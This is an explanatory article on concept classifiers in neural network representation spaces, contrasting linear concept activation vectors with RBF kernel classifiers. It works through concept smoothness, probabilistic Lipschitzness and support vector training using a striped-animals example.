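# Concept smoothness and radial basis function classifiers in neural network representation spaces

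## What is a concept classifier, and why let its boundary curve?

A concept classifier is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity carries information about a named property, such as "striped". Interpretability researchers use it to help explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The usual concept classifier is linear, meaning it draws one flat boundary between striped and unstriped examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argued in *Concept Activation Regions* that ordinary training gives no reason to expect such a boundary to exist. They proposed a weaker requirement called concept smoothness, which is roughly that inputs with similar internal representations should mostly match in whether the concept is present. A classifier that relies on smoothness can have a boundary that is curved or in several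 separate pieces. The usual choice is a radial basis function (RBF) classifier, which classifies a new input by its distance from labelled examples.

### Representations and concept examples

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. Cutting the network f after a chosen layer splits it into two functions, f = l∘g, where the circle means "first g, then l". The function g maps an input x, such as a photograph, to the list of numbers that the chosen layer produces, and l maps that list to the output, such as a probability for each species of animal. The list h = g(x) is the representation of x at that layer. If it contains d numbers, h is a point in a d-dimensional representation space, where we can define distances, directions and boundaries. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*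 (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that d reaches a few million in the first few layers of Inception v3, a widely used image-recognition network. Every layer gives a different g and so a different space, so a claim such as "this network separates striped from unstriped images" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

The user defines a concept by collecting positive examples, which show it, and negative examples, which lack it, then runs both sets through g. This method goes back to Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), who stressed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that the concept need not be one of the network's output classes and the examples need not come from its training data. Some of their experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. Their negatives were random photographs, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar used inputs known to lack the concept, such as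 cows for "striped". The difference matters because the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found in a skin-cancer application that the choice of negatives can substantially change what the concept vector means.

A concept classifier takes a reading at some point in a network without changing the network's weights. Alain and Bengio, who called their classifiers "probes", compared them to thermometers for this reason.

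### The linear classifier and its direction

A linear concept classifier computes a single number for each representation,

w·h + b,

where w is a list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·h means "multiply each entry of h by the matching weight and add up". A positive result counts as "concept present", a negative one as "concept absent". The points where the result is exactly zero form the boundary: a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3, and a hyperplane in general. Training consists of choosing w and b so that the positive and negative examples fall on their proper sides as far as possible, usually by logistic regression or with a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin. If some hyperplane gets every example right, the two sets are linearly separable.

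The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the positive side. Kim and colleagues named it the concept activation vector (CAV) and used it to test whether a concept influences a prediction. For example, they check whether moving a zebra photograph's representation a tiny step along the "striped" CAV raises the probability of "zebra". The network's score for that concept and class is the share of zebra photographs for which the probability rises. Because even a random set of images yields some vector, they added a significance test. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random negatives, and keep the result only if the scores are consistent.

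A linear classifier relies on the strong assumption that a concept has the same direction everywhere in the representation space. A step along w raises the score w·h + b by the same amount wherever it starts, so "more striped" has to be the same direction for a tiger as for a zebra.

### The striped-animals argument

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) had already objected that these methods assume a classifier, usually a linear one, can pick out the concept, although nobody trained the network to make that possible. They changed the network by inserting a module during training that aligns the axes of a layer with chosen concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar pointed out that this requires knowing the relevant concepts before training, and preferred to leave the network as it is and change the classifier. Their argument rests on the difference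 between a class, which the network learns to predict, and a concept, which it does not.

Consider an image classifier with the four classes tiger, lion, cow and zebra, and take h from its last hidden layer. The remaining function l gives each class k a score α_k·h + β_k. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Lion and tiger come out equally probable exactly where their scores are equal, which is where

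(α_lion − α_tiger)·h + (β_lion − β_tiger) = 0.

This is the equation of a hyperplane. A network of this kind that classifies animals correctly must therefore have lions on one side of it and tigers on the other, and a hyperplane must likewise separate every other pair of classes. Alain and Bengio found evidence of this when they trained linear probes to predict the output classes from successive layers of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. On images held out from the probes' training, the error fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output.

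Stripes appear nowhere in this reasoning. Suppose the last hidden layer has sorted the animals by two properties, whether they are big cats and whether they live on the African savanna. The four classes then sit at the corners of a square:

| | African savanna | elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **big cat** | lion | tiger (striped) |
| **hoofed animal** | zebra (striped) | cow |

The corners have coordinates (1, 1) for the tiger, (−1, 1) for the lion, (1, −1) for the cow and (−1, −1) for the zebra. If each α_k equals the coordinates of its own corner and every β_k is zero, the softmax layer classifies all four animals correctly. A tiger, for example, scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion" and "cow", and −2 for "zebra". A horizontal line separates the cats from the hoofed animals, and a vertical line separates the savanna animals from the rest.

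No straight line separates the striped animals from the others. If w·h + b were positive at both striped corners, the sum of the two values would also be positive. The coordinates of tiger and zebra cancel in that sum, leaving 2b, so b would have to be positive. If w·h + b were also negative at both unstriped corners, the coordinates of lion and cow would cancel in the same way, and b would have to be negative. Since b cannot be both, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four corners right, for instance by separating the tiger from the other three and misclassifying the zebra.

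The square is a special case. There are 16 ways to label its four corners as striped or unstriped, and a straight line can produce all but the two diagonal patterns. The problem also depends on the drawing being flat. If we lift the tiger and the zebra off the page, a flat sheet fits below them and above the lion and the cow. Real representation spaces have so much room for this kind of lifting that separating the training examples proves very little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 everyday concepts on a late layer of ResNet-50, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. The layer had far more dimensions than there were images, and all 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training. On new images, the average accuracy was 81%. A flat boundary should therefore be judged on inputs it was not fitted to, and the striped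 animals show only that it may fail on them.

A pattern much like the diagonal one occurs in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a small language model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for telling the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move, so "black" lies on a diagonal just like "striped". One can read this as a warning about linear classifiers, which mostly missed colour information that was present, or equally as a warning about the choice of concept, since a better choice made the linear classifier nearly perfect.

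### Why linear classifiers remain the default

Despite the argument, training a linear classifier is still arguably the most common way to find a concept from labelled examples, according to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. This is partly because linear classifiers are simple. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The user also has few settings to choose.

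The larger advantage of a linear classifier is probably that it gives a direction, the CAV. Kim and colleagues used the CAV to measure sensitivity. Researchers also use it to change a representation h: if v is the CAV scaled to length one, replacing h with h − (v·h)v removes the component of h along the concept direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) lists further uses, including correcting models that have learned to rely on artefacts such as a timestamp in a medical image. A curved boundary has no single vector for these uses, because its perpendicular changes from point to point. However, Pahde and colleagues also found that the weights that best separate two sets can point away from the concept's true direction, because they compensate for unrelated variation in the data.

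Linear classifiers often work. Nicolson and colleagues put their typical accuracy at 80–95%, which is short of true separability but good enough for many purposes. Some success is to be expected because much of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, so later layers can easily use a feature that lies along a direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many properties that researchers have found along directions in language models, including sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. It also lists exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The mathematical results that favour linear structure cover only the last layer before the output, so they don't show whether the middle layers are linear too. In *SwordBench* (2026), Zaigrajew,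 Baniecki and colleagues call linearity the foundational assumption of the field, though they grant that its universality is disputed. In their tests on image models, the best linear classifiers did as well as curved ones.

A given concept may well be linearly separable at a given layer, but this is not guaranteed. A user who does not want to assume it needs a classifier whose boundary can curve to fit the data when the concept occupies two opposite corners of the square.

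### Kernels

Such a classifier needs a way to express how alike two representations are, and this is the job of a kernel. A kernel is a function that takes two points and returns a number, their similarity. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

exp(−γ·(distance between the two points)²).

The function equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The positive number γ controls how fast it falls, so the larger γ is, the closer two points must be to count as similar. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, write the same function with a length σ in place of γ, where γ = 1/(2σ²). Functions that depend only on distance are called radial basis functions, which is where the RBF classifier gets its name.

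With one of its two points held fixed, the Gaussian kernel is a round bump centred on that point. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) explains that adding and subtracting bumps in different places can produce functions of almost any shape. The line where such a function crosses zero can bend or split into separate pieces. Hofmann and colleagues explain this flexibility by treating a kernel classifier as linear in a different space, whose coordinates are combinations of the original ones. For the square, adding the product of the first two coordinates as a third is enough. This product is 1 for tiger and zebra and −1 for lion and cow, so a flat plane separates the two pairs. A kernel gives the classifier the benefit of such extra coordinates, even infinitely many, without computing them.

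The square also shows how the Gaussian kernel converts distance into similarity. Neighbouring corners are 2 units apart and opposite corners about 2.8. With γ = 0.5, a photograph at the tiger corner has similarity 1 to the other tigers there, about 0.14 to a lion or a cow, and about 0.02 to a zebra. The zebra is the least similar animal, even though it is the only other one with stripes. A classifier that compares total similarity to striped and unstriped examples still gets all four corners right, because the examples at each corner outweigh those at the two neighbouring corners.

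## What does it mean for a concept to be smooth?

If lions and tigers had shared a corner of the square, some of the examples nearest to a new photograph would have had stripes and others would not, and the kernel comparison would have failed on the four animals. Concept smoothness rules out this kind of mixing. Crabbé and van der Schaar stated it formally as Assumption 2.1 of their paper, but did not quantify several of its terms. They also treated every linearly separable concept as smooth, which is true only under an extra condition.

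### The assumption

Take the representations of the user's positive and negative examples at one layer. The concept is smooth at that layer if it is possible to divide the whole representation space into two parts, a region R and the remainder R′, that meet two requirements:

- **Majority:** R contains many more positive than negative examples, and R′ many more negative than positive ones.
- **Agreement:** if two points are close together in a high-density part of the space, both lie in R or both lie in R′.

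R is the concept activation region (CAR). For the striped animals, it has two separate pieces, one around the tigers and one around the zebras. The assumption does not limit the number of pieces or require them to be convex.

The majority requirement amounts to a level of classification accuracy. Suppose there are 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and R contains 160 of the positives and 40 of the negatives. Positives outnumber negatives 4 to 1 inside R, and the ratio is reversed outside it. A classifier that answers "striped" inside R and "not striped" outside it is therefore right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote "much greater than" (≫) without saying which of these ratios would be enough, so the accuracy typical of linear classifiers might already meet the requirement.

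The agreement requirement restricts where the border between R and R′ can run, without reference to the concept. In a continuous space, every border has points on either side that are arbitrarily close together, so the requirement can hold only if the border stays out of the high-density parts. For the square, the border must run through the empty space between the corners.

It is less clear what "high-density" refers to. Crabbé and van der Schaar defined concept density as the average kernel similarity to the positive examples minus the average similarity to the negative ones. They pointed out that this difference is close to zero both where there are no examples nearby and where positive and negative examples are equally common. Only the second case is evidence against smoothness, because the border of a smooth concept should pass through empty regions. The density in the agreement requirement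 therefore has to measure how many examples of either kind are nearby, which is closer to the sum of the two averages than to their difference. This measure still depends on the kernel's bandwidth.

### Why the scale has to be stated

If "close" and "dense" can mean anything, every concept counts as smooth on a finite set of examples, unless a positive and a negative example have exactly the same representation.

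To see this, let s be the smallest distance between any positive and any negative example. Let R be the set of points whose nearest example is positive, and R′ the set of all other points. All the positives are then in R and all the negatives in R′, so the majority requirement holds without exception. Call a point dense if an example lies within s/4 of it, and call two points close if they are less than s/2 apart. A dense point in R lies within s/4 of a positive example, and a dense point in R′ lies within s/4 of a negative one. Those two examples are at least s apart, so the two points are at least s − s/4 − s/4 = s/2 apart. They are therefore not close, and the agreement requirement holds too.

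The argument does not depend on what the labels mean, so labelling the photographs by coin toss would also produce a smooth "concept" by this standard. At the other extreme, if "close" covers the whole data set, no concept is smooth, because all the dense parts of the space would have to be on the same side. A claim that a concept is smooth is therefore meaningful only if it states a scale. That scale should also be large enough for a typical representation to have neighbours within it, because a point with no neighbours meets the standard whatever its label.

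Perfectly separating the training examples is weak evidence that a concept is smooth, because a classifier can do the same with labels assigned by coin toss. That classifier fails on new examples, since a new photograph that lands next to a positive example is positive only half the time. Crabbé and van der Schaar found a milder version of this problem when they compared kernels on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for concepts such as "contains a loop". The Matérn kernel, another function of distance, classified every training example correctly, but the Gaussian kernel did better on held-out images.

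### From semi-supervised learning to concepts

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted the smoothness assumption from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their source was a 2006 textbook edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien. Its opening chapter, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, begins with a version for ordinary supervised learning: if two points are close, their outputs should be close. Without some assumption of this kind, we could not generalize from a finite training set to new cases. According to a footnote, the property is strictly speaking continuity, but "smoothness" is the customary word.

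The semi-supervised version also requires the two points to lie in a high-density region. If a chain of close points runs from one example to another through a dense region, each point should agree with the next, so the two ends are likely to agree even if they are far apart. This leads to the cluster assumption, that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. A class may still occupy several clusters, as "striped" does. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should lie in a low-density region. The chapter illustrates this with handwritten zeros and ones. A shape exactly on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

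Semi-supervised learning relies on the cluster assumption to make unlabelled data useful. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, concluded that, without very strong assumptions about how labels relate to the data, unlabelled examples cannot improve the guarantees on how many labelled ones a learner needs. Theorists therefore had reason to state such assumptions precisely. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, objected that an earlier formulation left "regions of relatively high" density undefined, and introduced an explicit density threshold chosen by the user. A lower threshold makes the assumption stricter because more of the space counts as dense.

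Later work quantified other parts of the assumption. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) has a parameter for the strength of the assumption and estimates it from the data. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) assumes a known minimum distance between points with different labels, which defines "close". *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) requires the probability of a label within each cluster to differ from one half by at least a set amount, which sets the size of the majority. Assumption 2.1 includes none of these numbers, but a user could add them.

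Applying the assumption to concepts changes what density measures. In semi-supervised learning, density describes how often inputs occur and can be estimated from a large unlabelled sample. Crabbé and van der Schaar estimated density from the concept examples alone, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. If a user collects examples of zebras and cows, they form two dense regions with a gap between them, but other animals that the user left out may fill that gap. A border can therefore appear to run through an empty region when many inputs actually fall there.

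The usual argument for the cluster assumption is also weaker in a network's representation space. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* defends the assumption on the grounds that classes exist at all, since people would hardly have divided objects into classes if the objects formed a densely populated continuum. This is reasonable for the objects people look at, but a network's representation space comes from training on some other task, and people had the word "striped" long before the network existed. A network that only has to tell cats from hoofed animals can place lions and tigers in a single dense cluster without making any mistakes.

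In semi-supervised learning, the smoothness assumption is a working hypothesis, and the classifier performs badly if it is false. Crabbé and van der Schaar used it partly as a definition, counting a concept as encoded in the representation space if the space is smooth with respect to it. They also listed it as the condition for their explanations to be valid. So if a concept is not smooth, one can conclude either that the network does not encode it or that the method does not apply.

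A representation can contain information about a concept even if the concept is not smooth in it. Suppose a layer records the exact number of stripes on an animal as a single coordinate. You can tell from the coordinate whether the number is odd, but the answer changes with every added stripe, since 41 is odd and 40 and 42 are even. A definition of "encoded" based on smoothness therefore excludes the concept "odd number of stripes" at any scale of one stripe or more. That may be sensible for describing how the space is organised, but it leaves out information that could be recovered from the representation.

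### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

A numerical version of the idea comes from Urner, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Access to Unlabeled Data can Speed up Prediction Time*. They started from the Lipschitz condition, a standard limit on how quickly a function f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · (distance between x and y),

for some constant L. This suits quantities that vary gradually, such as probabilities. For yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, it is very strict. Two opposite labels differ by 1, so the points that carry them have to be at least 1/L apart. In a connected space, where one can move between any two points without a jump, only a label that never changes can satisfy the condition everywhere.

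Urner and her co-authors relaxed it by allowing some points to break the rule and limiting how many. A labelling satisfies probabilistic Lipschitzness with a function φ if, for every distance λ > 0,

Pr[ a random point x has an opposite-label neighbour within distance λ ] ≤ φ(λ).

The smallest φ that satisfies the definition gives, for each distance λ, the share of points with an opposite-label neighbour within that distance, so it cannot fall as λ grows. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, refined the definition to count only neighbours that occur with positive probability, so labels in regions where data never occur have no effect.

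Suppose the representation is a single number between 0 and 1, with the concept present above 0.5 and absent below. The table compares three ways the data could be spread over this interval. Each entry is the share of points with an opposite-label neighbour within λ.

| Spread of the data | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Thinning steadily to nothing at 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 36% |
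| Even, but empty between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

With evenly spread data, every point less than λ from 0.5 has an opposite-label neighbour within λ, so the share of such points is 2λ. In the second row, the density is proportional to the distance from 0.5, and the share is 4λ². Urner's general rule is that if the density near the boundary grows as the distance from it to the power α, the share grows as λ to the power α + 1. In the third row, no point has an opposite-label neighbour within λ until λ exceeds 0.2, the width of the gap.

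The border and the labels are the same in all three rows, so the differences come only from how much data lies near the border. If labels were assigned by coin toss to continuously spread data, every entry would be 100%, because every neighbourhood would contain both labels. Probabilistic Lipschitzness therefore rules out the trick that let any finite set of examples pass, provided φ describes the whole distribution of inputs and not just the sample.

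The curve also shows how quickly smoothness can change with distance. Suppose the photographs of each animal fill a disc of radius 0.3 around its corner of the square. Neighbouring corners are 2 units apart, so the nearest striped and unstriped photographs are 1.4 units apart. The concept "striped" is therefore perfectly smooth at any distance below 1.4, but at a distance of 2 every photograph has a neighbour with the opposite label.

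φ is stricter than Assumption 2.1 in one respect, because any kind of opposite-label neighbour, however rare, is enough for a point to count. If the network puts one photograph in a thousand in the wrong disc, at random places, every point has some chance of a wrongly placed neighbour nearby, and φ rises to 100% at all distances. The majority requirement of Assumption 2.1 would still easily be met. One way to reconcile the two is to apply φ to the division into R and R′ instead of to the labels, and report the majority separately. A statement such as "R and R′ are each 95% pure, and 2% of representations are within 0.5 of the other region" would supply the numbers that the assumption lacks.

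Urner suggested that probabilistic Lipschitzness could measure the quality of a feature representation, and Crabbé and van der Schaar used smoothness in a similar way nine years later. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) estimates a related quantity in the representation spaces of pretrained models, based on how often nearby points have different labels.

Smoothness alone does not make a concept easy to learn, however. Urner proved a bound for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new point the label of the closest example. If the data lie in a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, the number of examples

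2/(ε·δ·e) · (√d / r)^d

is enough to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Here e is about 2.718, and r is the distance at which φ reaches ε/2. Setting ε and δ to 0.1 and r to 0.2 gives about 3,700 examples in two dimensions and about 70 trillion in ten. Better algorithms cannot avoid this growth in general, since Urner also proved that for some equally smooth distributions every learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d.

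Crabbé and van der Schaar found that 200 examples of each kind were often enough, even for Inception v3, whose layers have thousands of dimensions. The representations must therefore have some helpful structure beyond smoothness. One possibility is that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, an assumption that *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* lists as separate from smoothness.

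### Does linear separability imply smoothness?

Crabbé and van der Schaar remarked that linear separability is "trivially included" in their assumption, as the case in which a hyperplane separates R from R′. They repeat in a figure caption that linear separability implies concept smoothness but not the reverse. The second half of this claim is correct, since the striped discs are smooth at any distance below 1.4 but no straight line separates them from the unstriped ones.

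The first half is not correct as it stands. A separating hyperplane meets the majority requirement because it puts all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other, but it can fail the agreement requirement if it cuts through a dense region. In the top row of the table, for example, a single cut at 0.5 separates the labels without error, yet one point in five has an opposite-label neighbour within 0.1. Urner lists the general case. For a linear boundary through evenly spread data, φ(λ) is a constant times λ, so it stays above zero however small the distance.

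A concept can be linearly separable without a gap between it and the remaining points. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like the outline of a rubber band stretched around pins. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) proves that a single linear unit can separate a concept from everything else exactly when the concept's convex hull does not meet the convex hull of the remaining points, including that second hull's boundary. For example, if the concept is all numbers above 0.5 and the rest are all numbers up to and including 0.5, the hulls do not meet, but there is no space between them.

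For a finite set of examples, two hulls that do not meet always have a gap between them, because each has finitely many corners. At a small enough scale, the remark is therefore true of the examples themselves, but it is also true of any labelling, separable or not. The gap may also disappear when new inputs arrive, as it did in the experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues.

Linear separability does imply smoothness if we add a margin. If a hyperplane separates the concept and every representation is at least m away from it, any two points on opposite sides are at least 2m apart, so the concept is smooth at all distances below 2m. A weaker condition is that representations become rare near the hyperplane, as in the second row of the table. Some points will then have neighbours with the opposite label, but few of those neighbours will be close.

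Concepts that cut a continuous quantity in two are the most likely to lack such a gap. Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments on bird photographs included concepts for size. Suppose a network represents size along one direction, the birds follow a bell curve along it, and "large" means above average. The concept "large" is then perfectly linear, but its boundary runs through the most crowded part of the data. About 8% of the birds are within a tenth of a standard deviation of the boundary, and about 38% are within half a standard deviation.

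The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. If the representations follow the same bell curve in each of 100 independent directions, two random birds are typically about 14 standard deviations apart, and the closest among 1,000 others is usually more than 10 away. Practically every bird is within 10 standard deviations of the boundary. So at any distance large enough for birds to have neighbours, nearly all of them could have a neighbour with the opposite label, even though a hyperplane separates the concept perfectly. For a concept like this, linear separability is a better assumption than smoothness, and it does not guarantee smoothness.

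A concept can be smooth without being linearly separable, or linearly separable without being smooth. It can also be both, as when a wide gap separates two clusters. Linear separability restricts the shape of the border more than smoothness does, but it allows more data to lie near the border.

### Smooth labels and smooth networks

Concept smoothness describes how labels vary across the representation space. It is easy to confuse with the smoothness of the network map g. The map is smooth if small changes to the input cause only small changes to the representation. In Lipschitz form, the distance between g(x) and g(x′) is at most K times the distance between x and x′, for some constant K.

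Smoothness of the map does not imply smoothness of a concept, or vice versa. A map that sends every photograph to the same point is perfectly smooth, but no concept is smooth under it at any scale, because striped and unstriped animals land in the same place. A map that sends every striped animal to 1 and every other animal to 0 makes "striped" perfectly smooth at distances below 1, but its output has to jump at some point as a photograph of a striped animal gradually changes into one of an unstriped animal.

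Researchers who want both properties may have to train for them separately. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), a thesis partly about adapting classifiers to new kinds of images, uses two penalties. The first makes the network confident on unlabelled images, which moves the decision boundary out of dense regions. The second penalizes the largest change in the prediction that a small perturbation of the input can cause. The thesis adds the second penalty because a large network can be confident on unlabelled images and still change its output abruptly between nearly identical inputs.

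If representations with opposite labels are at least λ apart, and g stretches distances by at most a factor K, then inputs with opposite labels are at least λ/K apart. For the striped discs, with λ = 1.4 and K = 10, turning a striped photograph into an unstriped one requires changing it by at least 0.14. Distant inputs, however, can still have nearby representations. Two photographs of a tiger from different angles may differ in almost every pixel, and much of the value of a learned representation comes from placing such photographs close together.

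The fitted classifier also has its own smoothness, measured by a norm on kernel functions. If a user chooses a very smooth classifier for a concept whose labels are not smooth at all, it will misclassify many of the examples.

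## How does an RBF classifier use smoothness?

An RBF classifier gives the nearest labelled examples the most influence, so it can be right only where most nearby examples have the same label as the point being classified. Concept smoothness is the assumption that they do. Crabbé and van der Schaar described two versions of the classifier. The first takes the sign of the concept density. The second, which they used to define the concept activation region, is a support vector classifier that adds up the same similarities but gives each example its own weight.

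We can work through the square of striped animals by hand, with one example per corner. The tiger and the zebra are positives, the cow and the lion are negatives, and γ = 0.5 as before.

### The concept density

With N positive and N negative examples, the concept density at a point h is

ρ(h) = (1/N) · Σ κ(h, p) − (1/N) · Σ κ(h, n),

where κ is the Gaussian kernel, p runs over the positive examples and n over the negative ones. (The 2022 paper puts γ inside the square, so its γ has to be squared to match the one used here.)

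Suppose a new photograph has the representation (0.8, 0.9), a short way from the tiger.

| Example | Striped? | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger (1, 1) | yes | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| zebra (−1, −1) | yes | 6.85 | 0.033 |
| cow (1, −1) | no | 3.65 | 0.161 |
| lion (−1, 1) | no | 3.25 | 0.197 |

The average similarity is 0.504 to the positives and 0.179 to the negatives, so the density is about 0.325. Nearly all the positive evidence comes from the tiger. The zebra adds less than either of the unstriped animals subtracts, but the close match to the tiger is enough to make the density positive. At the origin, all four examples are equally far away, each with similarity 0.368, so the density is 0.

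For this layout the density at a point (x, y) simplifies to

ρ = (2/e) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2) · sinh(x) · sinh(y).

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, has the same sign as its argument, so ρ is positive exactly where x and y have the same sign. The border consists of the two axes, and the positive region is two opposite quadrants, one for tigers and one for zebras.

The size of the density matters as well as its sign. At (5, 5), far from all four animals, ρ is still positive but only about 0.00000006. A rule that uses only the sign will classify this point as striped with no real evidence, just because the tiger is the closest animal.

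### The sign as a classifier

Calling a point striped wherever ρ is positive gives a Parzen window classifier. Each average in the formula is, up to a constant factor, an estimate of how often examples of one kind occur near h, and the classifier chooses the label with the larger estimate. This is the best possible decision if the estimates are accurate and both labels are equally common.

The classifier also has a geometric interpretation. A kernel is a dot product in a feature space, κ(h, h′) = Φ(h)·Φ(h′), where Φ(h) is the position of h in that space. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes the Parzen window classifier as one that measures the distance from Φ(h) to the mean of each class. Hofmann and colleagues showed that the resulting formula is the density plus a constant, which Crabbé and van der Schaar left out. The constant is half the average similarity among the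 negatives minus half the average similarity among the positives. In the square both averages are 0.509, so the constant is zero and the two interpretations agree. They differ if, for example, the striped animals form a tight bunch and the unstriped ones are scattered.

Smoothness matters because the averages blur everything within about one bandwidth. For the Gaussian kernel, a natural measure of this distance is 1/√(2γ), which is 1 unit in the example. If the label stays mostly the same over this distance, blurring does little harm and makes the result depend less on which examples the user happened to collect. If the label changes within this distance, the two averages cancel. For instance, moving the lion to the tiger's corner lowers the density there from 0.37 to −0.06, so the classifier mislabels the tiger, one of its own examples.

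### The support vector classifier

The Parzen window classifier has to compare every new point with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar gave this cost as their reason for moving to a support vector classifier, which they presented as a sparse version of the same thing. Its output is

s(h) = Σ aᵢ yᵢ κ(h, hᵢ) + b.

Here hᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ is +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, aᵢ is a weight of zero or more, and b is a constant bias. Points with s(h) above zero make up the concept activation region. The output is linear in the feature space: s(h) = w·Φ(h) + b, where w is the sum of the aᵢ yᵢ Φ(hᵢ).

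Training asks for an output of at least 1 at every positive example and at most −1 at every negative one, and lets the classifier fall short at a price. It chooses w, b and the shortfalls ξᵢ to minimize

½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ s(hᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A shortfall above 1 means that the example is on the wrong side. The user sets the penalty C, and a very large C gives a hard-margin classifier, which allows no shortfall if it can avoid one. Since the feature space of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, software solves an equivalent problem in the weights. It maximizes

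Training the RBF classifier means finding the coefficients aᵢ that maximize Σ aᵢ − ½ Σ Σ aᵢ aⱼ yᵢ yⱼ κ(hᵢ, hⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ C and Σ aᵢ yᵢ = 0.

This formula uses only the similarities between examples. Hofmann and colleagues explain that an example has a weight of zero if its output is on the correct side and greater than 1 in magnitude, so the sum can skip it. The remaining examples are the support vectors, and those that fall short of the target of 1 have the maximum weight, C.

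In the square, symmetry gives all four weights the same value, a, and makes the bias zero. The output at the tiger is then a·(1 + 0.018 − 0.135 − 0.135), or about 0.748a. For the hard-margin classifier, this output must be 1, so a is about 1.338. The output at the new photograph is then about 0.87.

The output is 2.675 times the density everywhere, so the boundary is the same as before. Under scikit-learn's default penalty of C = 1, the weights all stop at 1 and the corners reach an output of only 0.75, but the boundary still doesn't move. More generally, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, a support vector classifier with equal weights is the Parzen window classifier up to scaling and a constant.

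The two classifiers draw different boundaries when the examples are less symmetrical. Suppose the user adds another tiger at (1.2, 1.2) and another cow at (1.2, −1.2). The hard-margin classifier already gives them outputs of 1.06 and −1.06, so both get zero weight and its boundary stays the same. The density does change, because there are now two tigers and only one lion. At the height of the original tiger and lion, the Parzen boundary moves 0.29 units towards the lion. That would be sensible if tigers were more common than lions among the inputs, but the user chose the examples and may have found more pictures of tigers.

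Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, showed what share of the examples the sparse version keeps as support vectors when there are many examples with noisy labels. With a Gaussian kernel, this share tends to twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, provided the penalty C shrinks as examples accumulate, but slightly more slowly than their number grows. Roughly, this is because exceptions to the local majority get the full weight C, and an equal total weight on the majority side has to balance them. For a concept with 10% unavoidable error, about a fifth of the examples would stay in the sum. With the 400 examples per concept in most of the 2022 experiments, even the full sum takes little compute, so the reweighting probably matters more than the compute saved.

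### How the norm limits change

The length ‖w‖ in the training objective is the norm of the classifier, and it controls how fast the output can change. The outputs at two points differ by w·(Φ(h) − Φ(h′)), and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. The squared length of Φ(h) − Φ(h′) is κ(h, h) + κ(h′, h′) − 2κ(h, h′), and a Gaussian similarity of a point to itself is 1. Therefore

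|s(h) − s(h′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · √(2 − 2κ(h, h′)).

*Lipschitz and Hölder Continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) states that, for kernels in general, a function's norm ‖w‖ is a Lipschitz constant for that function if we measure distance through the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, this distance is never more than √(2γ) times the Euclidean distance, so ‖w‖·√(2γ) is a Lipschitz constant with respect to Euclidean distance.

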